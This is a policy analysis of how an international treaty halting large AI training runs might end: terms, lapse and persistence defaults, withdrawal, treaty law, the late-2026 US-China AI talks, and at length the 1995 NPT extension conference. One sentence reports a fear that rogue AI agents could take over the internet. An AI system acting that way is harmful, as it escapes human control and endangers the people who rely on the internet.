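# Fixed terms, extension conferences and expiry defaults for an international halt on AI training

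## What a duration clause decides in a treaty to halt AI training

An AI training halt is an international agreement that forbids training AI systems above a set limit, usually on the amount of computation used. Like most treaties, it would have a duration clause, which sets how long the treaty lasts and how the parties extend or end it. No halt treaty exists, so any account of how one would end is an inference from draft texts, theory and treaties on other subjects.

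Suppose governments agree to a five-year halt, and on its last day some want to renew it, others want a higher limit, and one wants to end it. Whether training can resume the next day depends on wording that negotiators settled five years earlier. Under a lapse default, the halt ends on a set date unless the parties decide to renew it, so developers could resume training if the parties failed to agree. Under a persistence default, the halt continues until the parties decide to lift it, so training would remain forbidden.

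A halt can lapse while the dangers that prompted it remain, in which case training resumes because diplomats ran out of time. It can also last too long, depriving everyone of the benefits of better AI after researchers have dealt with those dangers. Most proposals envisage an end to the halt to avoid this second mistake, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that the mechanism for ending it has had little attention because early work concentrated on the restrictions.

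### What a halt restricts

Training is the stage at which developers run data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. The usual measure of this work is the number of floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For an ordinary large language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. A treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would forbid that run but allow developers to train the same model on half the text.

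Models would keep improving under a ceiling of this kind, as Finke points out, because developers would still find better data and better algorithms. An unchanged ceiling would probably permit more capable systems in year five than in year one, so the halt would become less restrictive the longer it lasted. If it lapsed after five years, developers could combine the methods they had improved in that time with as much computation as they could buy.

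A slowdown lets the most advanced systems keep growing at a limited rate, whereas a halt sets a ceiling that no training run may exceed. A halt whose ceiling rises every year is in practice a slowdown. Finke imagines governments raising the ceiling in steps as they meet agreed conditions, and notes that a high enough ceiling amounts to ending the agreement.

### The term, the default, the decision rule and the right to leave

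Several provisions together determine how long a treaty lasts. The first is the term, the period written into the treaty. START, the 1991 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, had a term of fifteen years. Many treaties have no term.

Setting a five-year term does not by itself settle whether the halt then expires or continues automatically. The default determines which happens if the parties reach no decision.

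The clause also sets the decision rule, which is how many parties, or which ones, must agree to change the default outcome. The rule might require all of them, a majority, or a named group that includes the leading AI powers. Its effect depends on the default. If every party must agree, one government can end a halt by refusing to renew it when the default is for it to lapse, or prolong it by refusing to lift it when the default is for it to continue.

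Separately, a withdrawal clause lets one party leave, usually after a notice period, while the treaty continues for the rest. Arms treaties often attach a condition to withdrawal. Under START and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, a government had to cite "extraordinary events" that had put its supreme interests at risk. Easy withdrawal can weaken even a strict default, because a halt with no end date and three months' notice binds each government for only three months at a time.

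The effect of a withdrawal depends on who withdraws. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration but only two parties, so it ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. A halt with many members would legally remain in force if a small state left. If the United States or China left, the other members would have much less reason to keep to the halt, so for those two governments a right to withdraw may be close to a right to end the treaty.

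### The main types of clause

The simplest clause is a fixed term with no renewal. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. Once the two governments had used the extension, the treaty could not be renewed again, and it has since expired. A five-year halt with no renewal clause would end in year five, whatever the parties then thought of the risk, unless they had negotiated a replacement.

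Negotiators who want to postpone the choice can instead set a fixed term and require an extension conference, where the parties decide whether the treaty continues and for how long. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, had a term of twenty-five years and an extension conference in 1995. A halt that copied this arrangement would still need a default, because a conference can end without a decision.

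Automatic renewal unless someone objects puts the burden of acting on whoever wants to stop, so it protects a treaty from neglect far better than from a determined opponent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and armament of warships, worked in nearly this way. It was to last at least about fourteen years and then continue until two years after any party gave notice, when it would end for all of them. Japan gave that notice. Such a clause is a persistence default only while no party objects. In the five-year example, at least one government wants to be out, and its objection alone would end the halt for everyone.

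Lastly, a treaty may have unlimited duration and a withdrawal clause. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no end date, and a party may leave on three months' notice with a statement to the United Nations Security Council. According to Finke, none has done so. However, the convention's long life is poor evidence of compliance, because Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation. If talks failed under a halt of this type, the ban would stay in force, and each dissatisfied government would have to decide for itself whether to withdraw.

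None of these clauses depends on whether the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke reviewed the termination provisions of a series of arms control and environmental agreements and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. That is an awkward precedent for an AI halt. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but the date isn't necessarily connected to whether large training runs have become safe, so Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and low on accuracy.

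### What treaty law supplies when the text is silent

Negotiators sometimes leave out what they cannot settle. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties between states, then supplies some of the missing terms.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty may end, or a party may withdraw, either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision for either. A party may not leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and even then it must give at least twelve months' notice.

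Together, these rules mean that a treaty banning large training runs without stating a duration would stay in force until every party agreed to end it. A government that wanted to leave would have to argue that the parties had intended to allow withdrawal. It would probably struggle to do so, because express withdrawal clauses are so common in arms control that leaving one out would look deliberate. If the treaty instead set a five-year term and didn't mention renewal, it would end after five years, and any party that wanted to extend it would need the others to consent again.

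That leaves Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. It bars a party from relying on such a change except in narrow cases, so the fact that circumstances in AI change every few months would not be enough by itself. A party may rely on a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

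Finke suggests that the most likely case under an AI halt would be a state outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But drafters of such a treaty already worry about this, so it is hard to call unforeseen. The same goes for a breakthrough in safety research or a sudden jump in capability. The third condition, that the change must transform the obligation, is also hard to meet. A rival's progress may make it far more burdensome to refrain from large training runs, but the duty stays the same, and a heavier burden does not obviously transform it. A government that expects to want a way out would do much better to negotiate a withdrawal clause at the start.

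### Where matters stand in late 2026

Restraining AI development became a mainstream political issue in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He feared that a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya instead read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic's hands.

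Of the agreements governments might reach with one another, Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement between the United States and its adversaries to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In favor of the speed limit, he argued that a country that goes from extremely fast to somewhat fast loses little strategic advantage and may gain a good deal of safety. That argument does not extend easily to a training halt, under which the leading country would give up much more.

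The governments have been less enthusiastic than the executives. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the responsibility lay with the companies, which could slow their research at any time, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

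Washington and Beijing did agree that month to talk. They held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade negotiations in the United States, as a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed at a summit to set up a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The two governments planned a further exchange for November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media commentary account, listed the expected topics as a shared classification of risks, rules for reporting incidents,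 and a place for AI in wider exchanges between the two countries, but did not include a limit on training.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026) says Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions a slowdown or a halt. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

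It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month, and there is no known report of one from the weeks around the summit. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and after the Shenzhen meeting its fate still appeared to depend on the Miami talks.

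## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's twenty-five-year term and its extension in 1995

The closest precedent for an extension conference is the 1995 conference at which the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent. Governments signed the treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being, but they may not pass them to others and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

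### Why the treaty had a fixed term

The treaty's main drafters, the United States and the Soviet Union, both wanted it to last indefinitely. Each proposed this in a 1965 draft, the Americans in August and the Soviets in September, along with the usual arms-control right to withdraw when supreme interests were at risk. They kept these terms in the identical drafts they presented in August 1967, according to Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts that American officials knew some non-nuclear states would object but assumed that the promise of regular review conferences would satisfy those states.

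Much of the opposition came from America's European allies. Italy's representative, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against imprisoning future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed. West German officials feared that the treaty would stop their industry from keeping up with modern technology. Neutral Switzerland argued that nobody could sensibly accept a permanent commitment in a field as fast-moving and unpredictable as nuclear science, and that non-nuclear states should not bind themselves permanently if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arsenals. Bunn (1994), who worked on the treaty as an American arms control official, adds that Germany and Italy relied on their alliance with the United States instead of their own nuclear weapons, and that alliance was not of unlimited duration either. Onderco connects these worries with the political scientist Barbara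 Koremenos's explanation that governments want flexible treaties when they are uncertain about the future. Governments negotiating an AI halt would probably hear the Swiss argument again, and it would be stronger because AI changes faster than nuclear engineering did.

In October 1967 Italy proposed that the treaty run for an unspecified number of years and then renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice of leaving. The treaty could then have continued without renegotiation, and governments could have left at regular intervals. The Soviet Union refused to allow such easy exits. Graham points out that a fixed term without automatic renewal had a different drawback, because governments that expected the treaty to end on a known date would feel pressure to be ready to acquire nuclear weapons the day after.

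The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the negotiations presented a compromise in January 1968. The treaty would run for twenty-five years, and a conference would then decide how much longer it should last. As Bunn explains, the co-chairmen took the idea of successive periods from Italy but replaced each government's separate chance to leave with a collective decision. The withdrawal clause, with its condition about supreme interests, did not change.

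Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote the leading history of the negotiations, thought the number twenty-five reflected the age of the nuclear era, which was then barely that old. West Germany preferred five to ten years, and Spain proposed twenty. Tanzania complained that the treaty would leave developing countries technologically backward for a quarter of a century. Italy tried once more to restore its exit clause. In response, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent the Italian foreign minister an agitated note, and Italy eventually voted for the text without the clause.

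### What Article X.2 left open

The compromise became Article X.2, which requires a conference twenty-five years after the treaty enters into force to decide whether the treaty will continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision requires "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty".

That means a majority of all the parties, including those that do not vote. With 178 parties in 1995, an option needed 90 votes, and abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting against it. But no nuclear power had a veto, and the decision would bind even the governments that had opposed it, without their having to ratify anything. Amending the treaty is far harder, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it then applies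 only to those that ratify it.

Under Article X.2, the conference could not end the treaty immediately, but a majority could extend it for a short fixed period, after which it would expire. Graham accepts that even a one-week extension would be technically valid, though contrary to the spirit of the clause.

A more serious gap is that Article X.2 has no rule for a conference at which no option wins a majority. With several options available, this could have happened, and people disagreed for years beforehand about what would follow. In 1988 Rajiv Gandhi, the prime minister of India, which had never joined, told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995 and called for a new one. Nigeria, which had joined, also spoke of expiry and warned that some non-nuclear states might have no incentive to endorse an extension. If they were right, a deadlock would end the treaty, and any group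 large enough to block a majority could threaten to end it.

Graham, general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in 1989 that after a deadlock, or even a boycott, the treaty would continue until the parties agreed otherwise. He relied mainly on the history of the negotiations. No participating government had argued that the treaty would end after twenty-five years, and Egypt had accepted the clause only on condition that it did not allow termination at that point. In 1968 the State Department had told the US Senate that the conference would decide "how much longer the treaty should continue". Shaker also concluded that the conference apparently had no power to end the treaty. The scholar Georges Fischer read the same negotiations differently and thought a majority could end the treaty after twenty-five years. Graham saw no conflict with his own view, because a majority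 could choose a later end date.

Graham's reading suited his government, and the negotiating history supports it better than the wording does. Extending a treaty for an "additional" period naturally suggests that the first period would otherwise run out. Bunn, who had been the same agency's first general counsel, seems to have been less confident of Graham's reading, since he wrote that the treaty's central bargain would be lost if the parties did not extend it. As late as May 1995, Algeria's delegate said the treaty had been close to expiry when his country joined a few months before, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995).

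The two lawyers also differed over successive periods. Graham thought the parties could meet every twenty-five years to certify that the treaty was working well and should continue. Bunn pointed out that Article X.2 provides for only one extension conference, so a second might have no legal authority. He warned that if the parties agreed in 1995 to a two-year extension followed by another conference, the treaty might end in 1997. He proposed that the 1995 conference authorize a series of twenty-five-year periods, each following the last automatically unless the parties voted to stop. Diplomats called this a "red-light" extension, which continues until a vote stops it and so has a persistence default. A "green-light" extension has a lapse default, because each new period needs a vote in favour.

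Nobody settled what would have happened to the treaty if the 1995 conference had deadlocked. An AI halt that copied the treaty's extension clause would lead to the same dispute unless it stated whether the halt continues or expires when the parties can't agree.

### The positions in April 1995

When the conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, America's European allies no longer objected to a permanent treaty. The opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, many of which thought the nuclear powers had not kept their side of the bargain. By Malaysia's count, the two largest nuclear arsenals held 40,000 warheads in 1995, up from 38,700 in 1970.

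The nuclear powers made several concessions in the weeks before the 1995 conference. On 23 March the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed on a mandate for talks to ban the production of fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) for weapons. On 6 April Britain and France dropped their request that a future test ban exempt safety tests. On 11 April the UN Security Council adopted a resolution with updated assurances for states without nuclear weapons, as the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, recorded. The United States had also given up its demand for a right to leave the test ban after ten years, according to *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005). Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, was president of the conference.

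Indefinite extension had much more support than the alternatives from the start. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, report that 116 states spoke in the general debate. About 80 backed indefinite extension in some form, 10 opposed it (seven of them Arab states), 7 supported alternatives, and the rest had not committed themselves. Dhanapala sounded out the undeclared delegations and concluded that there was a majority for indefinite extension, but that many of its members also wanted much more done about disarmament.

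Delegations had submitted three proposals by the deadline of 5 May. Canada's, on behalf of 103 states, would simply make the treaty permanent. Mexico's would also make it permanent, but added recommendations on a test ban, fissile material, disarmament and stricter reviews. Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed a red-light extension, in which one twenty-five-year period would follow another unless a majority of the parties decided otherwise. So even the organized opponents of permanence wanted a treaty that would continue by default. Malaysia, one of the sponsors, told the conference that the plan would in effect have provided indefinite extension while giving the parties a legal basis for holding the nuclear powers to account.

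The Non-Aligned Movement never agreed on a common position. Nigeria preferred a single short extension, Venezuela had its own version of the rolling plan, and Egypt refused to endorse any option without progress on bringing Israel into the treaty. Non-aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, in the conference's second week, but still could not agree. Rauf and Johnson think the rolling plan might have attracted wider support if the movement's leaders had proposed it months earlier.

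Opponents of indefinite extension probably suffered their greatest loss when South Africa changed its position. It had dismantled its own nuclear weapons a few years before, and its new democratic government carried unusual moral authority. At an earlier preparatory meeting, South Africa had raised the idea of a rolling twenty-five-year extension. It failed to unite enough of the non-aligned states behind the idea and, under pressure from the United States and its allies, came to support indefinite extension, according to the Acronym Institute. On 19 April its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, announced the new position. He also called for stronger reviews and a set of principles to serve as a "yardstick" of how well governments were keeping their promises. With these, governments could press the nuclear powers without limiting the life of the treaty.

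### Secret ballots and public signatures

Delegations argued about how to vote from before the conference opened until the day before it decided. The non-aligned group wanted a secret ballot because it feared pressure on its members. The Western group and the Eastern group, which included Russia, wanted the traditional open roll-call. Delegations generally agreed to vote on all proposals simultaneously, dropping the least popular if none won a majority. This stopped supporters of permanent extension from holding a quick vote on their proposal alone. Delegations had still not settled whether the ballot would be secret, and the secretariat prepared for both kinds.

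The non-aligned states had grounds for their fear. Christopher Westdal, Canada's disarmament ambassador, said afterwards that "of course pressure was applied". Rauf and Johnson say that the nuclear powers and their allies approached governments endlessly, and that many of these approaches only irritated states that had already decided in favour. They conclude that most states wanted permanence, or something close to it, for their own security. Rauf had been a member of the Canadian delegation, which coordinated much of the campaign, so he was not a neutral observer.

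Before the conference, Canada had drawn up a list of 74 governments to lobby, of which 27 leaned towards indefinite extension, 19 leaned against it and 28 were undecided. In New York it collected signatures for a one-sentence decision making the treaty permanent. The decision had 65 signatures by 1 May, reached the legal majority of 90 on 4 May and had 111 a week later, while the rolling plan finished with 14. Signatures came slowly because some supporters of permanence, including Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland, were reluctant to sign early. They worried that a visible majority would force the extension through before delegates had agreed on principles and reviews.

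The public list had some of the effect of an open ballot, since a government that had signed could hardly oppose the proposal openly afterwards, though it could still do so in a secret ballot. Dhanapala and Rydell note that many of Canada's co-sponsors found Mexico's proposal attractive, so the result of a vote was not certain. Malaysia later claimed that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome, and Nigeria claimed that several more states would have chosen rolling periods in a free vote. Nobody can test these claims now, but uncertainty about the result gave even the side with 111 signatures a reason to avoid a vote.

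### How the conference decided without a vote

Dhanapala had hoped from the start to avoid a vote, because he believed a division over the treaty's duration would damage confidence in it. Early in the second week he began private consultations with about 25 delegations, including the nuclear powers, the coordinators of the regional and political groups, and South Africa, Mexico, Indonesia, Iran and Egypt. He asked South Africa to put its ideas into two documents, one on principles and one on reviews. He presented wording for the extension only when delegates were close to agreement on both. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, suggested linking the documents with cross-references so that nobody could later treat the extension as a separate matter.

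The extension decision had to be worded so that opponents could let it pass without endorsing it. In Dhanapala's draft of 7 May, the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension. Some governments found even this too close to approval, and he removed the two words. Under the final text, the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the treaty continues indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that outcome. All the parties could accept this as a statement of fact, including those outside the majority.

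The Arab states nearly upset the arrangement. In 1994 Egypt had told the United States that it would not support even a long extension unless Israel took a concrete step towards joining the treaty. On 9 May, with the package almost ready, fourteen Arab states submitted a resolution calling on Israel to join and expressing concern about its nuclear facilities, which international inspectors could not visit. The United States refused to single out Israel. Dhanapala had already postponed the extension decision by 48 hours and now had to ask for another 24.

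The negotiations that followed involved President Clinton, who was in Moscow. They produced a weaker resolution that did not name Israel but called on the remaining non-members to join and supported a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When the Arab states would not sponsor it, the United States, Britain and Russia did, which gave it more weight. Iran then objected to a passage endorsing the Middle East peace process, and the final meeting started almost two hours late.

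Shortly after noon on 11 May, Dhanapala told the conference that a majority clearly existed and that he saw no need for a vote. Hearing no objection, he declared the three decisions adopted. The conference adopted the Middle East resolution a few minutes later.

Several states objected after the decisions had passed, though none of them had spoken up when Dhanapala asked. Malaysia's delegate said that indefinite extension "does not have the consensus of the Conference". Syria said it could not agree to the extension while Israel stayed outside the treaty, Nigeria and Egypt said for the record that they did not support it, and Iran described the result as a "conditional indefinite extension". If they had demanded a vote, they would have risked losing both the vote and the promises that came with the package, whereas a dissenting speech carried little risk.

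The goodwill did not last, and on 12 May the conference failed to agree on a final declaration about how well the treaty had worked since 1990. Rauf and Johnson report that Britain and France seemed satisfied with their victory and reluctant to compromise on disarmament, while some non-aligned states felt that the others had already pushed them too far. Dhanapala and Rydell put more of the blame on lack of time, because the extension had occupied the most senior diplomats for weeks.

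### What the majority paid for consensus

In exchange for a decision without a vote, the supporters of permanence accepted three things:

- **Regular reviews with more substance.** After the first review conference, later ones had taken place only when a majority of the parties asked for them. They would now happen every five years, with preparatory meetings, normally of ten days, in each of the three years before. These meetings would discuss how to carry out the treaty as well as procedure.
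- **Principles and objectives.** The parties promised to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by the end of 1996 and to begin talks at once on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The nuclear powers also undertook to pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal.
- **The Middle East resolution.** This committed the parties to work for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the Arab states required it as their minimum condition for letting the extension through.

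Only the extension was legally binding under Article X.2. Dhanapala called the decisions on reviews and principles "politically binding", and the preamble to the extension refers to both. A government that broke these promises might be embarrassed, but the breach could not reopen the question of how long the treaty would last. Rauf and Johnson therefore reject Iran's description of the extension as conditional. The concessions made for the extension were also smaller than they look, because the United States had decided before the conference began to negotiate a test ban.

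The side favouring indefinite extension had 111 signatures and needed only 90 votes, but it still made concessions, partly because its members were divided. Many had signed Canada's proposal while wanting firmer commitments on disarmament, and they might have favoured Mexico's version if the talks on principles had collapsed. A large group outside the majority was unhappy with permanence but open to persuasion. Rauf and Johnson estimate that the decisions on principles and reviews brought perhaps a third of the parties to accept indefinite extension without a vote.

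The supporters of permanence also had to consider how the losers of a vote might react. The withdrawal clause lets a party leave on three months' notice, and Bunn had warned that after a narrow vote the losers "might go home mad and even withdraw". The nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and it could not do that if the countries most likely to acquire them left. The non-aligned states had also had majorities for their positions at earlier review conferences and had refrained from forcing votes. If the nuclear powers and their allies had forced a vote in 1995 and won, they could hardly have complained if others later did the same to them.

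The parties to an AI halt might face a worse version of this difficulty. In 1995 the most powerful governments wanted the treaty to continue and needed to win over the weaker ones, whereas the leading AI powers might want to leave a halt. A majority could vote to prolong the halt over American or Chinese objections, but if both countries could withdraw, the majority would probably have to offer them concessions to stay.

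### What became of the promises

Governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, as they had promised, although France and China carried out further tests in the meantime. It has still not entered into force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. No treaty bans the production of fissile material for weapons. Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Middle East has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States and Russia did cut their arsenals heavily after 1995, but New START, the last treaty to limit them, has expired.

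At later review conferences, the parties made more promises, agreeing on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and twenty-two actions in 2010 (Kimball and Rydell, *The NPT in 1995*, 2020). They have agreed on nothing comparable since.

| Review conference | Agreed final document? | Main result or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | First review of the treaty |
| 1980 | No | No consensus |
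| 1985 | Yes | The document recorded a disagreement over a test ban |
| 1990 | No | Test ban |
| 1995 | No | Disarmament, though the extension package passed |
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen steps on disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Disputes over the agenda and earlier promises |
| 2010 | Yes | Twenty-two actions on disarmament |
| 2015 | No | A proposed conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
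| 2026 | No | Iran |

Two of the four review conferences before 1995 failed to agree on a final document, as have four of the six since. These are too few conferences to show that making the treaty permanent weakened the reviews, and the recent failures had other immediate causes. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues.

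The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and never submitted the eight-page draft for a decision. He called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

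The treaty nevertheless stayed in force, because its survival no longer depended on any conference. If it had been set to lapse unless renewed by consensus, the quarrel over Iran could have ended it. Allowing a majority to renew it would have offered some protection, since neither Iran nor the United States could have blocked an extension alone, but review conferences do not decide whether to extend the treaty.

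### Whether the non-nuclear states lost their leverage

Critics of the 1995 decision argue that the non-nuclear states gave away their best means of pressing for disarmament. Nigeria's delegate told the conference that a permanent treaty without a disarmament timetable removed the urge to negotiate quickly. Malaysia's delegate called such a treaty a "carte blanche" for the nuclear powers. Dhanapala shared some of these doubts and had personally preferred automatic twenty-five-year extensions that a majority could vote to stop, because the possibility of losing an extension would have given the nuclear powers a reason to keep their word.

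The timing gives this argument some support. The nuclear powers made several concessions in the weeks before the conference and accepted a deadline for the test ban during it. Once they had secured the extension, they showed little flexibility over the final declaration. However, the Cold War had recently ended and disarmament was easier than it had been for decades, so they might have made some of these concessions without an extension conference. The 1996 test ban also came after the non-nuclear states had supposedly lost their leverage.

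However, the non-nuclear states probably could not have credibly threatened to let the treaty lapse. Bunn explains that for most of them, the treaty's main benefit is the assurance that their potential enemies will not acquire nuclear weapons. If it ended, the five nuclear powers would still have their arsenals, while every other member would have to wonder what its neighbours were building. Bunn feared that even a two-year extension could lead some governments to plan nuclear weapons of their own. The opponents of permanent extension seemed to understand this. Nigeria and Malaysia reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty in the same speeches in which they criticized its extension, and none of the three proposals before the conference would have ended it.

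But the non-nuclear states also had leverage that did not depend on destroying the treaty. The nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent and wanted nearly everyone to accept that. A government could withhold its signature or ask for a vote with little harm to itself, so the threat was believable, and the non-nuclear states used it to win the package of 1995. It could work only once, because after the extension they had nothing left to withhold. Each party still had the right to withdraw, but only North Korea has tried to use it, and for most members withdrawal would mean giving up the protection they valued.

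Whether the non-nuclear states could have kept more bargaining power depends on which alternative they could have obtained. Under the rolling plan that Indonesia and its allies proposed, the first chance to stop the treaty would have come in 2020. The nuclear powers would not have needed anyone's vote then, because the next twenty-five years would have begun automatically unless a majority of parties chose to end a treaty that most of them relied on. The plan would have preserved a deadline and some publicity, but much less bargaining power than the non-nuclear states had in 1995. To recreate that power, they would have needed a green-light extension, under which the treaty could end for everybody unless the nuclear powers found a majority to renew it every twenty-five years.

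## Why states limit some treaties in time and leave others open-ended

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's twenty-five-year term was a compromise, but governments limit agreements in time so often that political scientists have looked for a general reason. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) gives the most developed explanation. Governments may know that an agreement will benefit them jointly without knowing how the benefits will be shared. A fixed term lets them try the agreement, find out who gains more, and then correct the terms.

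### A model of learning from experience

Koremenos models an agreement between two states over two periods, in an article reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007). Both states know the total gain from the agreement, g. The first expects a share m and the second expects the rest, g − m. Once the agreement takes effect, the actual division differs from the expected one by e, so the first state gets m + e and the second gets g − m − e. The value of e is the same in both periods, but neither state knows it in advance. What Koremenos calls agreement uncertainty is greater when e could take a wider range of values.

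The states cannot observe e directly, because their fortunes also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. If a country's income rises by $50 billion after it joins a research venture, its government cannot tell at first how much of the gain came from the venture rather than a good harvest. Koremenos calls this unrelated variation noise. Because the noise changes from one period to the next, the effect of the agreement becomes clearer with time.

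The states first choose between one agreement covering both periods and a one-period agreement that they then renegotiate. Renegotiating takes effort, but it lets them restore the division they originally intended.

Suppose two governments expect to split a total gain of 8 equally in each period, but one will actually get 6 and the other 2, and neither knows which it will be. Each dislikes this risk enough to accept a guaranteed 3 instead of an even chance of 2 or 6. Under a two-period agreement the uneven split continues, so the second period is worth 3 to each government when it signs. Under a fixed term of one period, they see who did better and then return to an equal split of 4 each. If renegotiating reduces each government's gain by 0.5, the second period is worth 3.5, so the fixed term is the better choice.

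If renegotiating costs 1.5 instead, the second period is worth only 2.5, and the governments would do better to sign for both periods and accept the uneven split. Noise can also make the longer agreement better. If renegotiating costs 0.5 but outside events hide the true division three times out of four, the governments can remove the risk only a quarter of the time. Removing it was worth 1 to each government, so the chance to do so is now worth about 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 it costs.

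Koremenos's simulation also uses a total gain of 8 and a renegotiation cost of 0.5. When she holds noise constant, states first prefer the long agreement, then switch to the renegotiated one as an uneven split becomes more likely. When she holds that likelihood constant and raises the noise, they switch from the renegotiated agreement to the long one.

Dislike of risk explains only part of these results. A state with a poor share of a long agreement sometimes does better by breaking it, and its partner then loses more than the state gains. A rough calculation with Koremenos's numbers suggests that removing the risk by itself would be worth less than 0.1 to her states. The fixed term is worth 0.5 to them mainly because a disappointed state can wait for the renegotiation instead of breaking the agreement. That benefit would matter a good deal in an AI training halt, where one large violation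 could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

If there are more than two periods, the states must also decide how long to wait before renegotiating. The noisier the environment, the longer the first term should be, because the parties need more time to see the agreement's effects.

### How the model fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Koremenos's main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments without nuclear weapons did not know how the treaty would affect their security, economies or political standing. In a 1968 debate at the United Nations, 62 percent of speakers raised concerns about security guarantees. Japan's nuclear industry worried that it might have to shut down plants so that inspectors could check the fuel.

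The risks were also unequal. At worst, the nuclear powers might find that they had wasted a lot of money on useless weapons. A country that gave up the option of nuclear weapons could lose far more if its neighbours later acquired them. Koremenos thinks this explains why the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a permanent treaty while many other governments wanted a trial period, even if both groups expected to gain.

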